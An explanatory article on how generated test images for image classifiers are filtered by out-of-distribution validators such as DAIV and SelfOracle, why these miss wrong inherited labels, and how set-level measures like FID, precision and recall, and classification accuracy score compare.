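# Out-of-distribution checks on generated images, and why they miss wrong labels

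## What are generated test images, and what can be wrong with them?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. It learns to do this from training data, a large collection of images labeled with the right class. Generated test images are artificial pictures that engineers feed to a classifier to find out where it fails. Programs called test input generators make these images faster than anyone can look through them, and some of the images are useless. Testers therefore often put an automatic filter, called a validator, between the generator and the classifier. Validators are typically out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score how much an image differs from the training data and reject it if the score passes a threshold.

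Engineers generate images because ordinary test sets are narrow. Developers usually split one labelled collection, train the classifier on one part and test it on another, so the test lacks whatever the collection lacks. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Tesla crash in which the car missed a white truck against a bright sky. Gathering a larger, more representative set of correctly labelled photographs is often infeasible or extremely laborious (Riccio and Tonella, 2022, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*). A generator can supply unusual images without anyone collecting more photographs, but it can't supply the labels.

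### The missing label

Much of the research uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and shows a pale digit on a black background. For example, a generator might alter an image of a 5 that the classifier under test labels correctly, and the classifier might then label the altered image a 6. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the altered image shows, and nobody has looked at it.

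Testers need to know the right answer before they can count a classifier's answer as wrong. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Test generators start from an image with a known label, called the seed, and assume that the new image keeps that label because the changes are supposed to be small. If the seed is labeled 5, every image generated from it is also labeled 5, and any other answer from the classifier counts as a failure.

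When a generator creates an image from scratch, there is no labelled original to take a label from, so the expected label is the class the generator was asked to produce. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) gave one of their generators the desired class as an extra input and another a text prompt that named it. Before altering such a starting image, their program checks that the classifier under test agrees with the expected label. This is a rather weak guarantee that the label is right, because the classifier's own accuracy is what is being tested.

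The clearest argument for inheriting labels comes from *DLFuzz* (2018), which presents a tool that makes very faint changes to pixels. Guo, Jiang and colleagues reasoned that if two images look the same to a person but the classifier gives them different answers, at least one answer must be wrong, so no manual labelling is necessary. This is sound as long as the images really do look the same. The researchers checked all 366 of their generated images and found none that had changed identity. But they were checking their own tool, whose changes they had deliberately kept imperceptible, so the result is little evidence that labels can be inherited when a generator redraws the whole figure.

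Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*, still list the absence of true labels as a key challenge of the field. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats a changed prediction as a signal worth following up rather than a definite error.

### Three ways of making the images

The oldest approach changes the pixels of an existing image. *DeepXplore* (2017) simulates effects such as different lighting or an object blocking part of the view. DLFuzz adds noise, and chooses it by calculus. It computes how each pixel would have to change to increase the quantity

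Σcᵢ − c + λΣnⱼ

where c is the classifier's score for the original class, the cᵢ are its scores for the closest rival classes, and the nⱼ are the outputs of neurons that earlier tests have seldom or often activated, depending on the setting. The weight λ balances the two aims of changing the answer and exercising more of the network. A nudge in that direction gives a new image, and the program repeats the step until the answer changes or its budget of steps runs out. Images made this way stay close to their seeds, which protects the label but leaves most of the possible inputs untested. Riccio and Tonella add that such corruption seldom occurs in the field, short of a faulty camera, so that it is more relevant to security testing than to ordinary functional testing.

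Nearly every possible arrangement of grey values on a 28-by-28 grid looks like static, so a generator that searches freely for images further from the seed tends to end up with static too. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) avoids this by searching inside a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a dataset. The model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The codes make up the model's latent space. The tool, Sinvad, turns the seed into a code (400 numbers for an MNIST digit), adds small random amounts to it, and decodes the result into a new image. The new images mostly look like digits, but it can be unclear which digit an image shows. One of the paper's own examples could be a 4 or a 9.

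Other generative models have a similar latent space. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image step by step, so it can turn noise into a picture, often guided by a text prompt. In all of these models, a small step in the code can change the style, pose or colour of the whole picture, which scattered pixel changes can hardly do. Newer test generators still work in latent space. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) mixes the codes of a GAN to find images near the point where a classifier's answer changes. The LATTE tool in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* pairs each seed with "anchors" from other classes and uses them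 to set the direction of the change. If the seed is a 5 and the anchor is a 6, it is unclear at what point the picture stops being a 5.

The remaining approach edits a description of the object and redraws the picture. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) does this for digits with a tool called DeepJanus. A tracing program converts the bitmap into a vector outline made of Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by a start point, an end point and control points in between. DeepJanus moves some of these points and renders the outline as a 28-by-28 image. In slides on their 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella show a single edit that moves one control point from (10.22, 17.30) to (8.10, 17.30) and leaves the rest of the segment unchanged, which slightly alters the bend of the stroke. *DeepHyperion* (2021) uses the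 same representation, on the grounds that minor edits to the curves keep the handwriting realistic.

This method requires a workable model of the object. A program can trace the outline of a digit, but a photograph of a pizza on a table is harder to model. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) could compare its tool with DeepJanus on digits and simple pictures of clothing, but not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two collections of colour photographs, because no suitable model existed for them. Even a digit with smooth strokes can end up with the wrong label. In the 2020 paper, one altered 5 still has the general shape of a five, but its upper part has closed into a circle, and Riccio and Tonella concede that it could be a nine.

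### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Conventional software can reject bad input. For example, a square root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number. A classifier has no such guard. One trained only on animals will label a photograph of a car as some animal, so someone has to decide which images are a fair test.

In their 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The input domain is the subject matter of the task, so a photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, however good the photograph is. The definition requires only that *some* class in the task fits the image. If a generator starts from a 5 and produces a legible 6, the result is still valid.

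Riccio and Tonella explain in a footnote that validity differs from realism, since a digitally altered picture of a dog may look extremely unrealistic while everyone can still see that it is an animal. Conversely, the car photograph is entirely realistic but invalid.

Being in-distribution is a separate property. An image is in-distribution if it resembles the training data according to a chosen score and threshold, so the result may change with a different score or threshold. Two validators that recur in this literature, DAIV and SelfOracle, both base their score on how well a VAE reconstructs the image. Whether this score tests validity depends partly on how validity is defined. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) notes that recent studies define invalid inputs as those that are under-represented in the training set. An OOD detector measures this kind of validity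 directly. Under Riccio and Tonella's definition, the detector is a proxy for human judgement, and one has to check how closely the two agree. Their definition seems more useful for testing, since generated images are meant to go beyond what the dataset already covers.

The images in MNIST all have a black background. Adding faint grey noise to the background of a 5 gives the image a property that no training image had, but people still read it as a 5 without hesitation. In the 2022 study, the validators rejected many noisy digits of this kind that human judges accepted.

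Finally, a generated image preserves its label if it still shows the class that the generator assigned to it. Judging realism or validity requires only the image, but judging label preservation also requires the label. For example, a clean image of a 6 is a good test image if it is labeled 6, but the same image has a label error if it is labeled 5.

Suppose, then, that a generator starts from the handwritten 5 and files three results as "5".

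| Image filed as "5" | Realistic? | In-distribution? | Valid? | Label preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 with grey noise in the background | Doubtful | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| A clean, well-formed 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A scribble that nobody can read as a digit | Possibly, as pen marks | Probably not | No | No class to preserve |

The entries for the scribble are less certain than they look. An unreadable image can consist entirely of familiar strokes and textures, and a score that responds to those may accept it. Some pictures also don't fit neatly into any row. A figure halfway between a 5 and a 6, which no one can confidently call either, is invalid by the definition above, even though neither label would be plainly wrong. The clean 6 is a simpler case, in which people see one class but the label in the file is another.

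The three images also cause different practical problems. If the classifier returns 6 for all of them, the test log records three failures. The classifier really did misread the noisy 5, so a validator that rejects that image discards a failure the tester was looking for. The scribble has no right answer, so the tester learns almost nothing from that "failure". The classifier read the clean 6 correctly, so an engineer who investigates the logged failure will be looking for a defect that doesn't exist.

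Wrong labels do more harm if the images are then used for training, which is a common next step. Guo and colleagues added 114 of their generated images, whose labels they had checked, to the training sets of three MNIST classifiers and improved accuracy by up to 1.8%. If the batch had contained sixes labelled as fives, the same procedure would have trained the classifiers towards mistaking sixes for fives.

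A tester wants a filter that keeps the noisy 5, discards the scribble, and either discards the 6 or moves it to the right folder. An OOD detector sorts images only by the in-distribution column of the table, where the mislabeled 6 has the best entry.

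## How does a validator decide whether one image fits the training distribution?

Validators differ in what their score measures and in how the tester sets the threshold.

### Rebuilding the image

DAIV and SelfOracle both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image, and a decoder, which rebuilds it. The tester runs a new image through both and measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. A VAE trained on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well and pictures of shirts badly, so a large difference suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

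The VAE comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. For each number in the code, their encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as large as possible over the training images:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is an image and z is a code. The encoder assigns x a distribution of codes, q(z|x), and E is the average over codes drawn from it. The decoder gives x the probability p(x|z) when it starts from z, and p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

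The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder can reproduce an image from the codes drawn for it. Most implementations assume that the decoder's errors follow a normal distribution. In that case, according to *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020), the logarithm reduces to the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction, so maximising the term means minimising that distance.

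The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how far the distribution of codes for an image is from p(z), and the minus sign makes this difference a penalty. For normal distributions, the penalty for each number in the code is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. A code that is far from the centre and very precise, say with μ at 2 and σ at 0.1, has a penalty of about 3.8. Without the penalty, the network could give every training image its own distant, precise code, which would be close to memorising the collection. The penalty makes the codes overlap, so the decoder has to rely on what the training images have in common.

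Kingma and Welling show that the two terms together never exceed log p(x), the logarithm of the probability the whole model gives to the image. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the probability of the training images, and this is the sense in which a VAE learns their distribution. Training does not use class labels, so the fives and sixes are mixed together.

SelfOracle's designers, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measure the error between an image x and its reconstruction x′ as the mean squared difference

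d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ(x − x′)²

where W and H are the width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and one channel.

This formula weights every pixel equally, regardless of how much it contributes to the digit's shape. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a generated 5 has a faint grey haze, which the VAE replaces with the usual black. If all 784 pixels are off by 0.1, the error is 0.01. If the VAE reproduces another image exactly except for a short stroke of 30 pixels, each off by 0.5, the error is 0.0096. The second error is slightly lower, even though a short stroke can turn one digit into another and the haze leaves the 5 readable.

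DAIV uses a more refined score, the reconstruction probability, which An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed because it takes variability into account. The decoder gives two numbers for each pixel, an expected brightness m and a standard deviation s. With normal distributions, the logarithm of the score is

−½ Σ[(x − m)²/s² + log(2πs²)]

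An error of 0.2 contributes 16 to the squared part if s is 0.05, but only 0.25 if s is 0.4. A grey dot in a corner that is always black therefore lowers the score more than a blurred edge where handwriting varies. A high reconstruction probability means a good fit, so DAIV rejects images that score below its threshold, whereas SelfOracle rejects images with an error above its threshold.

Both scores depend on the VAE reconstructing unfamiliar images badly, which it does less reliably when the training data are very varied. When Riccio and Tonella trained both validators on ImageNet, the validators accepted all 80 generated images, including some that are hard to make out. They attribute this to the VAE having learned so many low-level features that it could reconstruct almost any image from them.

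### Setting the threshold

To set DAIV's threshold, the tester needs a second collection of images that clearly don't belong to the task. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, who designed the method, require in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) that these images have the same dimensions as the training images but show different categories of thing. For MNIST they chose FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, they chose CIFAR-10.

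They compute the reconstruction probability of the images in both collections, try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F-measure:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the aim is to detect anomalous images, precision is the share of rejected images that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous images that the validator rejects. The F-measure combines the two. For MNIST, the best threshold gives an F-measure of 0.99, and the validator wrongly rejects 0.3% of the real digits and accepts 1.42% of the clothing images. For SVHN, the F-measure is 0.94, and the corresponding error rates are 2.4% and 6.19%.

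These figures measure how well DAIV distinguishes digits from clothing, and house numbers from photographs of other things. The calibration includes no badly drawn or mislabeled digits, so a high F-measure doesn't show whether DAIV can detect either. Riccio and Tonella add that the choice of anomalous collection is critical, because one that overlaps with the training data causes many false alarms. Even an obviously different collection can fail. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign a higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They chose MNIST and SVHN partly because models trained on those collections don't have this problem.

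Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle, which needs no anomalous images for training, to warn a self-driving car when conditions differ from those in its training footage, for instance because of snow or darkness. In 72 simulated drives, it predicted 77% of the crashes and off-road episodes, up to six seconds ahead. The driving networks output steering angles, so the monitor had no class labels to check.

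The threshold comes from the errors on ordinary data. If the error at each pixel is roughly normal, with a variance of its own, the sum of the squares roughly follows a Gamma distribution. This is a skewed curve over positive numbers with density

f(t) = βᵅ tᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βt) / Γ(α)

where t is the reconstruction error, α controls the shape of the curve, β controls how far it stretches, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The program finds the α and β that make the observed errors most likely. The tester then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, meaning the share of real, acceptable images that the validator may reject, and the program sets the threshold where exactly that share of the curve lies beyond it.

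If a tester fits the curve to the errors of 10,000 training images and chooses a rate of 1%, about 100 of those images will have errors above the threshold, and SelfOracle would reject them even though they are training data. At 0.01%, it would reject about one. In Stocco and colleagues' driving example, α is 15 and β is 392, so the mean error is about 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.065 for a rate of 1% and about 0.086 for 0.01%.

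Lowering the false-alarm rate also makes the filter more lenient towards generated images. The rate limits only the mistakes on real images, and nothing in the method limits how many bad images get through. The actual false-alarm rate can also differ from the chosen one. In normal driving conditions, the VAE version for one of the car models raised false alarms in 4.2% of short stretches of footage when the rate was set to 5%, and in 0.3% when it was set to 1%.

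Published accounts disagree about SelfOracle's false-alarm rate in the most important comparison with human judges, the 2022 study by Riccio and Tonella. Riccio and Tonella give the rate as 0.01%. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam and colleagues also use 0.01% but say this is a hundred times smaller than the 2022 rate, which would then be 1%. Out of 10,000 real images, SelfOracle would reject about one at 0.01% and about 100 at 1%, so it is worth checking the code before repeating the comparison.

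The two validators can disagree a lot. Riccio and Tonella ran both on 100 images of house numbers that DeepXplore had altered. SelfOracle accepted 99% and DAIV accepted 51%, although their VAEs had very similar architectures. Riccio and Tonella attribute the gap mainly to the different training procedures, and observe that DAIV classified about half of the images as more likely to belong to CIFAR-10.

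### Measuring distance from the training data

Instead of redrawing the image, other validators use a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers, called features, and measure how far this list is from the lists for the training images. Distances between features can reflect shapes and objects better than distances between pixels, though this depends on how the network learned its features.

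Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), a method by Ruff and colleagues that Maryam and colleagues included in their 2026 comparison, trains a network to pack the training images into a small ball, or hypersphere, in the space of features. In its "soft-boundary" version, training minimises

R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. φ(xᵢ) is the feature list of training image xᵢ, c is the centre of the ball, R is its radius and n is the number of training images. The term R² favours a small ball, and the sum adds a cost for each training image that remains outside it. The setting ν determines the trade-off and caps the share of training images outside the ball. For a new image the score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖², and the validator rejects the image if this exceeds R². A simpler version leaves R out of training, minimises the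 average squared distance to the centre, and sets a radius afterwards.

Maryam and colleagues use the standard setting, which allows up to 10% of the training images to lie outside the boundary. For 10,000 images that is up to 1,000, compared with 100 for SelfOracle at a rejection rate of 1%. Labels can also influence the check indirectly. Deep SVDD itself uses no labels, but for ImageNet they took the features from ResNet-50, which had learned them by predicting ImageNet classes. They did this because training Deep SVDD on such a large and varied collection would have taken too many resources.

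A single ball suits a collection of similar images, but photographs of a thousand kinds of object against all sorts of backgrounds form several separate clusters. Maryam and colleagues point out that a tight ball then excludes many good images, while a loose one includes bad ones. On MNIST, the ball has to hold all ten digits, so a convincing 6 belongs inside it just as a 5 does.

The Mahalanobis distance allows for separate clusters. The tester runs the training images through the classifier, takes their features from the layer before the last, and calculates the average feature list μₖ for each class k. Then the tester estimates how the features vary around these averages and collects the variances and correlations in a matrix Σ. For a new image with features h, the score is the smallest value, over all classes k, of

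(h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its usual variation. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 1. An image 2 units from the average along the first feature scores 1, because such deviations are common there, while the same deviation along the second feature scores 4.

This method needs class labels because the tester averages the training images in each class. But it measures a generated image's distance to the *nearest* average, whichever class that belongs to, so a clean 6 labeled "5" passes because it is close to the average for sixes. To check the assumed label, the tester would have to measure the distance to the average for fives instead.

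Nearest-neighbour methods compare the new image with individual training images rather than with averages. A typical score is the distance to the k-th closest image, or the mean distance to the k closest. DeepRoad, a testing tool for self-driving cars, has a check of this kind. The check runs each image through VGG19, a classifier trained on ImageNet, compresses the features to three numbers, and averages the 100 smallest distances to a training set of 600 images. Stocco and colleagues used it as a baseline for SelfOracle, but the original code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version with 3,000 training images and the 500 smallest distances. SelfOracle predicted misbehaviour better than this version did. The neighbours may well have known classes, but the distance calculation doesn't use them.

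### Reading the classifier's confidence

A tester can also do without a second model and take the score from the classifier under test. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where fₖ is the logit for class k. The maximum softmax probability is simply the largest pₖ, and a low value counts as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. If a digit classifier gives a clean 6 a logit of 9 for "6" and 0 for each of the other nine classes, the maximum is about 0.999, and the image passes easily.

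Related scores use the logits directly, which keeps some information that softmax discards. The maximum logit is the largest fₖ, and the energy score is based on log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Adding 5 to every logit, for example, raises the maximum logit by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability often perform similarly on small collections such as CIFAR-10, but that the maximum logit can do much better on ImageNet, which has many classes.

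All these scores depend on class labels, because the classifier learned from labelled images. They are also awkward for screening test images. A classifier is sometimes confidently wrong and sometimes unsure about an image that any person could read. A filter that discards low-confidence images will discard some of these readable images, which are true failures that the tester wants to find. Stocco and colleagues rejected softmax for their driving monitor because they considered it an unreliable measure of confidence in complex networks.

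A tester cannot tell good tests from bad ones by comparing the classifier's answer with the assumed label. The generator keeps only images for which the two differ, so the comparison would flag every test in the batch.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on classifiers trained on four image collections, using photographs of scenes, textures and house numbers from other collections as the foreign images. No single type of score was best in every case. With VGG-13, an older image network, the energy and maximum-logit scores performed best when the foreign images were fairly similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features improved as the difference grew. With vision transformers, a newer design, scores based on reconstructing features did well at every level of difference. Good results on these photographs are weak evidence that a score will work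 on generated images, which often differ from the training data by a bent stroke or a little noise.

### What goes in and what comes out

| Method | Score | Do class labels shape the score? | How the tester sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | Reconstruction probability; low means unfamiliar | No | Best F-measure against an anomalous collection |
| SelfOracle | Mean squared pixel error; high means unfamiliar | No | Chosen false-alarm rate on a fitted Gamma curve |
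| Deep SVDD | Squared distance from one centre | Only if the features come from a network trained on labels | Radius that leaves a set share of training images outside |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the nearest class average | Yes, they define the averages | Often a chosen false-alarm rate |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from the closest training images | Only through the network that supplies the features | Often a chosen false-alarm rate |
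| Maximum softmax probability | The classifier's highest class probability; low means unfamiliar | Yes, they train the classifier | Often a chosen false-alarm rate |

All six methods use only the image from the test case to compute a score. Some scores also depend on labels, but only those of the training images. If a tester relabeled the generated image from "5" to "6", every score would stay the same.

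### The case for using a validator

Dola and colleagues made the main early case for validators in 2021. They wanted to know how many images from existing generators lay outside the training distribution, and how those images affected the measurements testers rely on.

DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic generated test images for eight classifiers, four for MNIST and four for SVHN. DeepConcolic combines symbolic analysis of the network's calculations with actual runs to find inputs that activate chosen neurons. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 randomly chosen test images per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single image and had 12 hours to run. The validator now called DAIV then sorted the resulting images.

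The validator classed 42% of the images as invalid on average, but the rate varied widely with the type of change. When DeepXplore covered part of an MNIST digit with a patch, over 90% of the resulting images were invalid for all four classifiers. When it blacked out small squares instead, under 1% were invalid. Of the images DLFuzz generated, 36% to 46% were invalid for three of the MNIST classifiers, under 1% for the fourth, and 9% to 20% for the SVHN classifiers. All of DeepConcolic's images were invalid.

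Dola and colleagues were concerned that such images waste developers' time and can also raise neuron coverage, a popular measure of how thoroughly a test set exercises a network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level for at least one test image. Bad images can raise it because they pass through the same neurons as good ones. Ordinary software usually handles bad input in separate code, so bad input can't raise the coverage of the main program.

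In one example from the paper, 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 36 of the 52 neurons in LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, and 100 invalid images activated 35. Together they activated 42, so adding the invalid images raised coverage from 69% to 81%. Part of this increase may come from using twice as many images, and adding a second batch of valid images would have made a fairer comparison. Across all classifiers, generators and four coverage measures, the invalid images reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of cases. In a quarter of cases, they raised total coverage by more than 10%, so a tester who aims for high coverage has no reason to avoid them.

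As a remedy, Dola and colleagues proposed building the validator into the generator. They added the weighted reconstruction probability to the quantity that DeepXplore increases at each step. The program keeps an image only if several classifiers disagree about it, which DeepXplore counts as an error, and its reconstruction probability reaches the threshold. This version produced 5.6 times as many valid images as the original for the MNIST classifiers and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, and it cut the average time per valid image from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Every image in the output counted as valid because the same VAE guided the search and judged the results.

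Dola and colleagues repeated the classification with PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes an image's probability density explicitly. Like the VAE, it separated MNIST from FashionMNIST with an F-measure of 0.99. But it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images, most of which the VAE had accepted, and over 60% of DLFuzz's SVHN images. They conclude that the number of invalid images is sensitive to the choice of model. Two models can agree on the calibration images and still disagree on generated ones, so the 42% is best read as one VAE's result. In 2022, Riccio and Tonella showed DLFuzz's digits to people, who accepted every image on which they agreed.

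Dola and colleagues consider an input valid if it comes from the training distribution, and the reconstruction probability is a reasonable way to estimate that. They don't discuss whether a valid image keeps the class of its seed. Riccio and Tonella later pointed out this omission, along with the restriction to generators that alter pixels. Some of the images that DAIV passed in 2021 may therefore have had wrong labels, but the study used no human judges and nobody counted them.

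## What do measures that compare whole sets of images check?

A validator scores one image at a time. Researchers who build generative models usually want to know whether the output as a whole resembles real images, so they use distribution-matching measures, which compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. These measures can reveal faults that no single image shows, such as a lack of variety. A generator might produce a thousand clean but nearly identical fives, and a validator would pass them all.

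### The Fréchet inception distance

The most common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). The tester passes both sets of images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and takes 2,048 features per image from a late layer. For each set, the tester computes the average of every feature and, as for the Mahalanobis distance, a matrix of variances and correlations, called the covariance matrix. Together they define a Gaussian, or normal distribution, in many dimensions. The FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

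‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and C₁ are the averages and the covariance matrix of the real images, m₂ and C₂ are those of the generated images, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better.

With only one feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. If the feature averages 10 in the real images with a standard deviation of 2, and 11 in the generated images with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1² + 1² = 2. Half of this distance comes from the shift in the average and half from the lower variety in the generated images.

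The Gaussian is a crude summary. If half of the generated images had a value of 8 and the other half 12, their average would be 10 and their standard deviation 2, the same as for the real images. The distance would then be zero, even though no generated image had the most typical real value. The formula also contains no class labels, so relabelling the images doesn't change the FID.

### Precision and recall

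A high FID can mean that the images look wrong or that they lack variety, and these faults need different fixes. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) therefore proposed a separate score for each. Precision measures how many generated images lie near real ones, and recall measures how many real images lie near generated ones.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compute precision and recall from nearest neighbours. They extract features from 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images with VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. They then draw a sphere around each real image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside any of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same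 way around the generated images.

Suppose there is one feature and each image's sphere extends only to its nearest neighbour. The real images have the values 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the generated ones 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.9. The sphere around the real image at 1 extends from 0 to 2 and contains all four generated images, so precision is 100%. The generated images are close together, so their spheres are small and only the real image at 2 falls inside one. Recall is 25% because the generated images cover only a small part of the range of the real ones.

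Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. One version produced good images with limited variety, and another produced varied images that were nearly all broken. The two versions had almost equal FIDs, but the one that produced broken images had much lower precision.

Precision averages a yes-or-no version of the nearest-neighbour check from the previous section, and like that check it ignores the assumed label.

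### Comparing one class at a time

*Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) objects that measures such as FID don't check whether an image satisfies the condition given to the generator. One remedy is to compare the images labeled "5" with real fives only, do the same for every class, and average the results. *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (2018) did this for ImageNet and called the result intra-FID. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes a similar class-aware distance. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) instead uses the Fréchet joint distance, which adds the label to each image's features and compares the combined lists.

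Experiments with deliberately mislabelled training data show how much the comparison by class matters. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, describe what a generator learns from such data. If errors depend only on the true class, the images labelled "5" follow the distribution

p(x | label 5) = Σ p(true class y | label 5) p(x | true class y)

where the sum runs over all classes. If 20% of the images labelled "5" are really sixes, a generator that learns this distribution will draw a 6 about once in every five requests for a 5.

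In *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary diffusion model on CIFAR-10 after giving some photographs a random wrong class. They measured the FID over all ten classes together and then for each class separately.

| Wrong labels in the training data | FID, all classes together | FID, average over classes |
|---|---|---|
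| 0% | 1.92 | 10.23 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 16.21 |
| 40% | 2.07 | 30.45 |
| 60% | 3.67 | 51.69 |
| 80% | 5.84 | 79.42 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the ordinary FID had barely risen, while the class-by-class figure had tripled. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) also found that the FID stayed roughly stable when half the training labels were wrong. But the share of generated CIFAR-10 images that a separate classifier assigned to the requested class fell from 94.1% to 40.6%.

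Class-by-class distances need many images of each class. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) puts the minimum at more than 2,048 correctly labelled images, because a smaller set can't give a full-rank covariance matrix for 2,048 features. It reports these distances for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but not for CIFAR-100, which has 500. *Collapse by Conditioning* (2022) leaves them out of its main results because there are too few images, and reports them in an appendix only after adding real images that the generators hadn't trained on. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so the published ImageNet distances also rely on fewer images per class than this minimum.

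### Training a classifier on the generated images

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) judged generators by whether their images could replace real training data. They replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with one generated for the same class. Then they trained a ResNet-50 classifier on these images, using the requested classes as labels, and tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy is the classification accuracy score (CAS). Unlike the FID, this score depends on the assumed labels.

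They tried three generators: BigGAN-deep, a GAN; VQ-VAE-2, an elaborate relative of the VAE; and a Hierarchical Autoregressive Model (HAM), which builds an image piece by piece. In the results below, top-1 accuracy is the share of real photographs for which the classifier's first choice was right.

| Training images | Width in pixels | FID | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 | 2.47 | 73.09% |
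| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 38.05 | 54.83% |
| Real | 128 | 1.61 | 68.82% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 4.22 | 40.64% |
| HAM | 128 | 46.05 | 54.05% |

At both sizes, the generator with the much better FID produced the worse classifier. Ravuri and Vinyals also varied BigGAN-deep's truncation, which restricts the random codes to the middle of their range, improving image quality but reducing variety. The setting with the best FID, 7.42, gave 39.07% accuracy, while the most accurate classifier came from a looser setting with an FID of 11.78. The tightest setting gave 5.11% accuracy, yet its Inception Score, an older measure that is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently, was 339, above the 332 for real photographs.

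Good images can also get a poor FID. When VQ-VAE-2 compressed and rebuilt the real ImageNet photographs, the copies looked nearly identical to the originals, but their FID was 8.69, worse than BigGAN-deep's best. A classifier trained on the copies still reached 69.90% accuracy.

The CAS, unlike a single distance for the whole set, can be broken down by class without estimating a covariance matrix for each class. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every real photograph in four classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. An engineer can use this result to decide which folders to inspect, but not to determine whether the images in them have wrong labels, are too alike, or lack some detail that the real objects have.

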